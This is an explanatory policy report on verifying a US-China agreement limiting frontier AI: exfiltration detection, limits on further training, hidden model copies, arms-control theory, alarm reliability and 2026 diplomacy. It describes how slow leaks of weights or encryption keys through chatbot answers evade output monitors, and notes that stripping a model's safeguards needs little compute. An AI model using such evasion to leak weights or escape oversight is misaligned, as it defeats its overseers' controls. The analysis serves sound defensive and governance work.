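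The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper gives it as less than 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. The difference matters if the rate applies to single tokens. For an honest answer of 500 tokens, a rate of 0.01 per cent would produce at least one false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, while a rate of 1 per cent would produce one almost every time.

Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which is to raise the alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. On four models with up to 32 billion weights, this rule raised the alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest series of 250 answers. It also missed all the simpler leaks in the test.

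Their own method examines whole answers. It first measures how often honest answers from a given model contain mismatches of various sizes. It then keeps a running score that rises when later answers contain more mismatches than expected. The alarm threshold is high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 1 per cent or less, however long monitoring lasts.

In simulations built from real model outputs, this method caught all the simpler leaks, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It did worse against a better-informed attacker who leaked data more slowly. At the fastest of the three slower rates, it caught every leak within 250 answers on two of the models but almost none on the other two. Honest answers from those other two models contained three to four times as many mismatches, which made the leaks harder to detect.

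Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can limit leaks through a model's answers but cannot eliminate them. Some of the leaks that the checks missed carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the chatbot with a million simultaneous users would need nearly two years to leak the 1.05-terabyte file, so the checks still give good protection against bulk theft. They give little protection to short secrets, because a 256-bit encryption key would leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Anyone who relied on encrypted weights would therefore have to store the key where a compromised server could not read it, as the SL5 draft requires.

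These results come from small models, the largest of which had about a thirtieth as many weights as the model in the example. The guarantee about false alarms also holds only while the model, its software and the mix of users' questions stay much as they were when the operator measured the honest answers. An operator that updated its software weekly might have to repeat the measurements every week.

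A bigger limitation for a treaty is that both papers assume an honest owner whose server has been compromised. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody steals the hardware, that every answer passes through a trusted log, and that data can't leave the data centre any other way. A government that wants to take its own model out of a declared data centre doesn't need to hide it in chatbot answers. Inspectors could control the log and the trusted server, but they would also have to control the building's doors and cables.

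### Limits on further training and on small-scale use

An agreement could also restrict what people do with weights they already have. The MIRI draft would prohibit more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model. This could stop a state from turning a published model into a much more capable one at a declared data centre, but it would not stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards, which can take far less computing. If removing them took further training on 10 million tokens, at six operations per weight for each token, the example model would need about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit.

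A limit on further training also does not address a model that is already dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains one. Models that can do AI research are a particular concern. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. The paper lists preventing the spread of such models among its mechanisms, but notes that this is not verification in the usual sense.

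Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of checks for thousands of chips. They think only two of the layers, chip security features and network taps, might also work for small-scale use of a leading model. Either could show exactly what code and data a chip handles, which might let a verifier confirm that a model's weights stayed encrypted and that it knew about every use of them.

They doubt that the other four would be reliable. Sixteen chips in a data centre of 100,000 account for 0.016 per cent of the computing, far too little to stand out in measurements of power use. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work depend on people who know about the violation, and one or two people could run a copy on 16 chips. If two people knew and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a year, the verifier would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding out that year.

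Chip security features and network taps are not ready for this yet, and both cover only the chips they are fitted to. They could show that nobody had misused a model on those chips, but they would not detect a copy on 16 older chips in an office.

### Why the absence of a copy is harder to prove

Copying model weights leaves the original file intact, so an inspector has no shortfall to measure. The only trace may be an entry in a log that the owner controls. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure a shortfall because any plutonium removed is missing from the store. Similarly, compute accounting can rule out a large training run at a declared data centre because the owner can use each chip-hour only once.

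A secret training run also gives the verifier weeks or months to notice heat, power use or a leak by an employee. A copy of the weights on a disk in a safe gives off no heat and needs no staff, so failing to find one in a search is very weak evidence that none exists.

To show that no stray copy of a model exists, inspectors would need to know what had happened to its weights since training, even if that was before the agreement took effect. By contrast, they can check for new training runs by counting chip-hours from the day the agreement takes effect. A service with 100 million customers would have loaded the example model onto its servers more than 6,000 times, not counting backups, and any of those copies could have been copied again.

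The best evidence that no hidden copies of a model's weights exist would be a continuous record, beginning before training, showing that the weights had never existed unencrypted outside monitored chips. The record would be only as reliable as the chips' security. No such record exists for models trained before this monitoring began. For those models, a verifier could still gather evidence that nobody was running thousands of hidden copies, but it could not show that no hidden copies existed.

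## Access, secrecy and the response to uncertain evidence

Inspectors who could enter any building, read every log and question anyone would miss far fewer hidden clusters and stray copies of a model. But they would also learn a great deal unrelated to compliance, while working at least partly for the government that their host most wants to keep out of its laboratories and military sites.

### Transparency against security

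Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the conflict between access and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information, for example in an attack, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

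Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit the building of large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors.

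Coe and Vaynman also model how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let λ be the chance that a cheat succeeds before the next check, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Success brings the cheat a gain G, compared with what it would get if caught and punished, and each attempt costs k. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, and therefore the most it can take away as punishment. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, cheating does not pay if

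[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

If G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20, the verifier needs to detect at least 39 per cent of attempts when the cheat has a 10 per cent chance of success, and 94 per cent when the chance is 20 per cent. Quick violations therefore need much closer monitoring, and a state that already owns enough chips can start a forbidden training run almost at once. The model also assumes that everyone learns of a successful violation, but a state might keep a finished AI model secret, which would make cheating even more attractive.

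In this model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the violation. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend heavily on whether inspectors can check AI data centres without learning their secrets.

### Where AI data centres fall

The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 military technologies on two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and they learn more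 unrelated secrets when integration is high.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: best prospects for agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited access |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

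AI data centres seem to belong in the dead zone because permitted and forbidden work look the same from outside, and the owner can switch quickly between them. The same building may also house commercial, military and intelligence work.

The comparison has limits because Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and excluded components such as microprocessors. Most of the excluded technologies would also be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No international agreement limits them, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that states had little to gain from such limits. That explanation would not apply to AI if both governments came to fear it.

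Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because military and civilian rockets were still too similar. By the 1970s, civilian rockets stood above ground at space centres while missiles sat in silos on isolated ranges, and the two governments were able to agree on limits.

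Governments could try to create a similar separation for AI by allowing large training runs only in designated buildings that did no other work. Inspectors could then examine those buildings closely without learning much about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. But companies could no longer use idle training chips to serve customers, and this would not help inspectors find secret clusters elsewhere.

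### Why a lower detection threshold needs more access

Coe and Vaynman use the example of nuclear weapons to explain why stricter limits need closer monitoring. A state with advanced nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of 100 weapons than under a complete ban, because a few secret weapons would matter less. They also expect inspections to be more intrusive if the forbidden activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to civilian work. These reasons for closer monitoring apply more strongly to AI as the threshold falls.

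| Cluster the verifier wants to find | Access it is likely to need | What else that access could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Mainly satellite images | Little that a rival could not already see |
| 10,000 H100s | Sales records and visits to some large sites | Who buys chips, and which sites do military work |
| 1,000 H100s | Electricity records and visits to many more buildings | How hospitals, factories and military bases operate |
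| 100 H100s or fewer | Audits and interviews at ordinary businesses | Trade secrets and people's private affairs |

Access also has to increase inside declared data centres, from a power meter for the whole building to sensors on every rack or chip. To find a secret job on 16 chips, the verifier might need to see the code and data on each chip, which the company most wants to protect.

China would find it awkward to provide even a list of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips. An honest declaration would show American officials how much equipment had evaded their export controls, and serial numbers might help them trace the sellers.

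### Better monitoring and confidential checks

Better technology may not ease the conflict, even though satellites and automated analysis can replace some visits. In *Proving the Negative*, an August article in War on the Rocks that draws lessons from the test ban talks, Daley (2026) argues that better analysis also extracts more secrets. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these records with data on hiring, publications and electricity. The verifier can also store everything, so the host has to consider what future AI systems might infer from it.

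Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks increase the fear of spying, so a better sensor could make agreement harder.

During the nuclear test ban talks, opponents of a complete ban used a real technical doubt to argue against it. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat, then argued that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled out an agreement. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about data centres on the seabed.

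Supporters of confidential methods reply that the verifier need not see the secrets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, claims that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. One such method is the zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that a declared training run used less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Confidential Computing has a similar purpose but relies on the security of a chip.

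The evidence supports this reply for narrow, well-defined tasks. Daley accepts that a well-designed zero-knowledge proof can limit what the verifier learns, under stated assumptions. He also cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six verification tasks. The British government's pilot with Anthropic showed that willing partners can run a confidential safety test. But none of this work tested a complete verification system against a hostile state. Daley wants such a system to let the host check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, but he considers it conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing can achieve this.

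Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if the verifier asks enough questions. If it can ask whether a run used more than a certain number of operations, and choose a new number each time, ten answers are enough to place the true figure in one of 1,024 ranges (2<sup>10</sup>). The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, which they have not begun to do. Amodo, which is building verification tools, wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some of the tools can check only one claim.

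A proof also covers only the computing that the prover submits to it. Confidential methods are therefore most useful for protecting secrets at declared sites. They help much less in the search for undeclared sites, which requires in-person inspection.

Some information may not need protection. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. If those figures include typical utilisation, publishing them would help with compute accounting. This argument does not apply to the location of a military cluster.

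### How much an alarm means

Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, which can be very harmful in practice. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been good at hiding its programmes, so the agencies were not surprised to find no direct evidence of them. If a verifier reasons this way, an honest state cannot show that it is complying.

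Checks with measured error rates are easier to interpret, but a single alarm can still be weak evidence. Suppose a verifier tests 2,000 data centres, of which 100 (5 per cent) are cheating. The test detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. It therefore flags 90 cheating sites and 95 honest ones, so only 49 per cent of alarms (90 of 185) are correct.

Now suppose the violations are smaller and the test detects only 20 per cent of them. It still flags 95 honest sites but only 20 cheats, so an alarm means cheating 17 per cent of the time (20/115). In general, if a fraction b of sites are cheating, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the probability that an alarm is real is

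bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If each test detects 90 per cent of cheats, about 81 cheats and five honest sites would fail both, so two alarms would mean cheating about 94 per cent of the time. But a verifier that acted only on double alarms would miss 19 cheats instead of ten. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, all with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

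| Share of sites cheating | One alarm, 90% detection | One alarm, 20% detection | Two alarms, 90% detection | Two alarms, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 17% | 94% | 46% |
| 1% | 15% | 4% | 77% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% | 24% | 2% |

The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on the share of sites that are cheating, which the verifier will not know. If two states mostly comply, the bottom row may be closer to the truth than the top one. In that case, even two alarms from a good test would more often be false than real.

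Both tests may also give false alarms for the same reason. For example, the 95 honest sites that failed the first test may have unusual cooling equipment that also distorts the second. All 95 would then fail again, and only 46 per cent of the sites that failed both tests would be cheating (81/176). A verifier would do better to follow a suspicious power reading with a different kind of check, such as re-running part of the declared work.

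Whether an alarm justifies action depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If shutting down an honest site does harm C, and leaving a violation alone does harm D, a shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of cheating is above C / (C + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two harms are equal, and just under 5 per cent if missing the violation would be 20 times as harmful. Two governments that agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about the shutdown, because one fears a catastrophe and the other fears lost business.

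### From a question to a shutdown

Because most alarms may be false, it makes sense to begin with responses that put little burden on an honest operator. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, such as closer inspection and the loss of access to each other's markets. A full sequence might have five steps, shown here with assumed times.

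| Step | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The operator explains the reading and supplies records | 3 days |
| Focused investigation | The verifier checks its sensors and re-runs some of the work | 7 days |
| Intrusive inspection | Inspectors enter the site, examine chips and interview staff | 14 days |
| Temporary shutdown | The operator stops the suspect chips under supervision | 1 day |
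| Penalties | The other state restricts trade or resumes work that the agreement forbids | Months |

The first four steps take 25 days. A secret run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 1,000 H100s takes 29 days, so the shutdown would stop it only if the verifier noticed the run within its first four days. On 10,000 H100s the same run takes three days and could finish before the operator answered the first question. A run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s takes 146 days, which leaves time for every step except perhaps the penalties.

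If a short lead in AI could be decisive, the verifier would need to pause suspicious training before investigating it. A paused run can resume from its last checkpoint, so it loses time but little work. A pause would do more harm if the same chips were also serving customers. In the example with 90 per cent detection, just over half of the paused sites would be complying with the agreement, and their operators would probably want compensation.

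The verifier would also have to stop anyone from removing the weights during the pause. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden run after its developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Penalties cannot recover the copies. They work mainly by deterring violations, and they might not deter a state that expected a decisive advantage.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a slow response to cheating need not rule out an agreement. A state that responds slowly would be just as slow in an open arms race, so it loses nothing by agreeing, provided the monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing beyond whether the state is complying. This argument is persuasive only if the agreement does not slow the response further. A state that had closed its AI laboratories and dismissed its researchers might need months to restart, and its rival could use that time. It might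 therefore insist on keeping some laboratories and chips in reserve, which its rival would then have to monitor.

It is also unclear who would decide that a violation had occurred. Daley envisions a jointly governed technical body that compares chip records with inventories and requests access when the evidence suggests a breach. This body could establish many of the facts, but the governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. If penalties needed approval from the MIRI draft's Executive Council, the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

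One possible solution is to let the technical body order a 30-day pause without a vote, as the MIRI draft allows for urgent changes to a compute threshold. The accused state would probably refuse to extend the pause, so inspectors would have 30 days to find convincing evidence, which is just enough time for the clarification, investigation and inspection in the table.

Evidence from spies is also difficult to use. Coe and Vaynman point to research on the risks of revealing that another state has cheated. Disclosure may make future cheating harder to detect, because the cheat learns how it was caught, and it may weaken other states' willingness to comply. But if the accuser keeps its evidence secret, other states have to trust its word.

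### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026, the United States and China had not publicly agreed to anything that would put such a system in place. According to the White House's account, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit in Washington to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new government dialogue was due to meet by November. The two governments could use the channel to send warnings and the dialogue to prepare an agreement, but neither provides a way to verify compliance.

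The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. These statements of intent include no limit on computing and no way to check one.

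The American accounts go a little further. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would be, when they would be ready or how they would apply. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer usually cannot tell whether a person or a program approved an attack.

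The White House accord of 29 September is between the US government and American companies. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could provide some verification within the United States. But the accord is voluntary, and China is not a party to it, so it gives the Chinese government no way to check American companies.

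In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western experts discuss three approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. They acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Their proposal does not commit either government.

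### Would either state accept inspection?

The case for an agreement is strongest if both governments worry more about surprise than about losing a race. Daley thinks they might then accept a system of mutual warning, in which each declares its large training runs and allows some monitoring but continues to develop AI. Such a system would be less demanding than a cap, and missing an occasional run would do it less damage. He assumes that neither side can count on turning a small lead into a lasting one, since a country in the lead that expected to do so would have little reason to warn its rival.

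The United States and China show some signs of shared concern about AI risks. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that a channel is feasible if both governments see similar risks, because neither could then withhold it to win concessions elsewhere. It cites tighter American oversight of leading models after Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, and China's growing interest in preparing for AI emergencies. But a government gives up very little by answering a call about an accident, so progress on the channel is weak evidence that either government would accept inspectors.

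Others want to develop the methods before governments need them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Technical work also came first for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of its verification system. Daley thinks AI would need much faster cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

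Sceptics doubt that the two states have compatible goals. Writing about arms control in general, Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States is trying to preserve, and that this makes meaningful agreements impossible. Coe and Vaynman answer this objection directly by arguing that a state does not have to trust its rival's intentions if monitoring exposes cheating at once and the state can respond. For AI, however, that condition is the hardest one to meet, especially if the agreement has to catch small violations.

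Recent statements give the sceptics better evidence. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He announced the joint guardrails a day later, but at the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes a Chinese professor, Cui Fan, who concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

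China also has reasons to be wary. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. An agreement that froze computing power at current levels would preserve the American lead that these rules protect. The same Global Times article calls three-way nuclear arms talks unfair while China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Chinese officials could make a similar argument about computing power.

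These objections might weaken if a serious accident frightened both governments, or if China caught up and each side had as much to lose as the other. For now, the public record shows more support for talking about AI risks than for letting a rival check compliance. The presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
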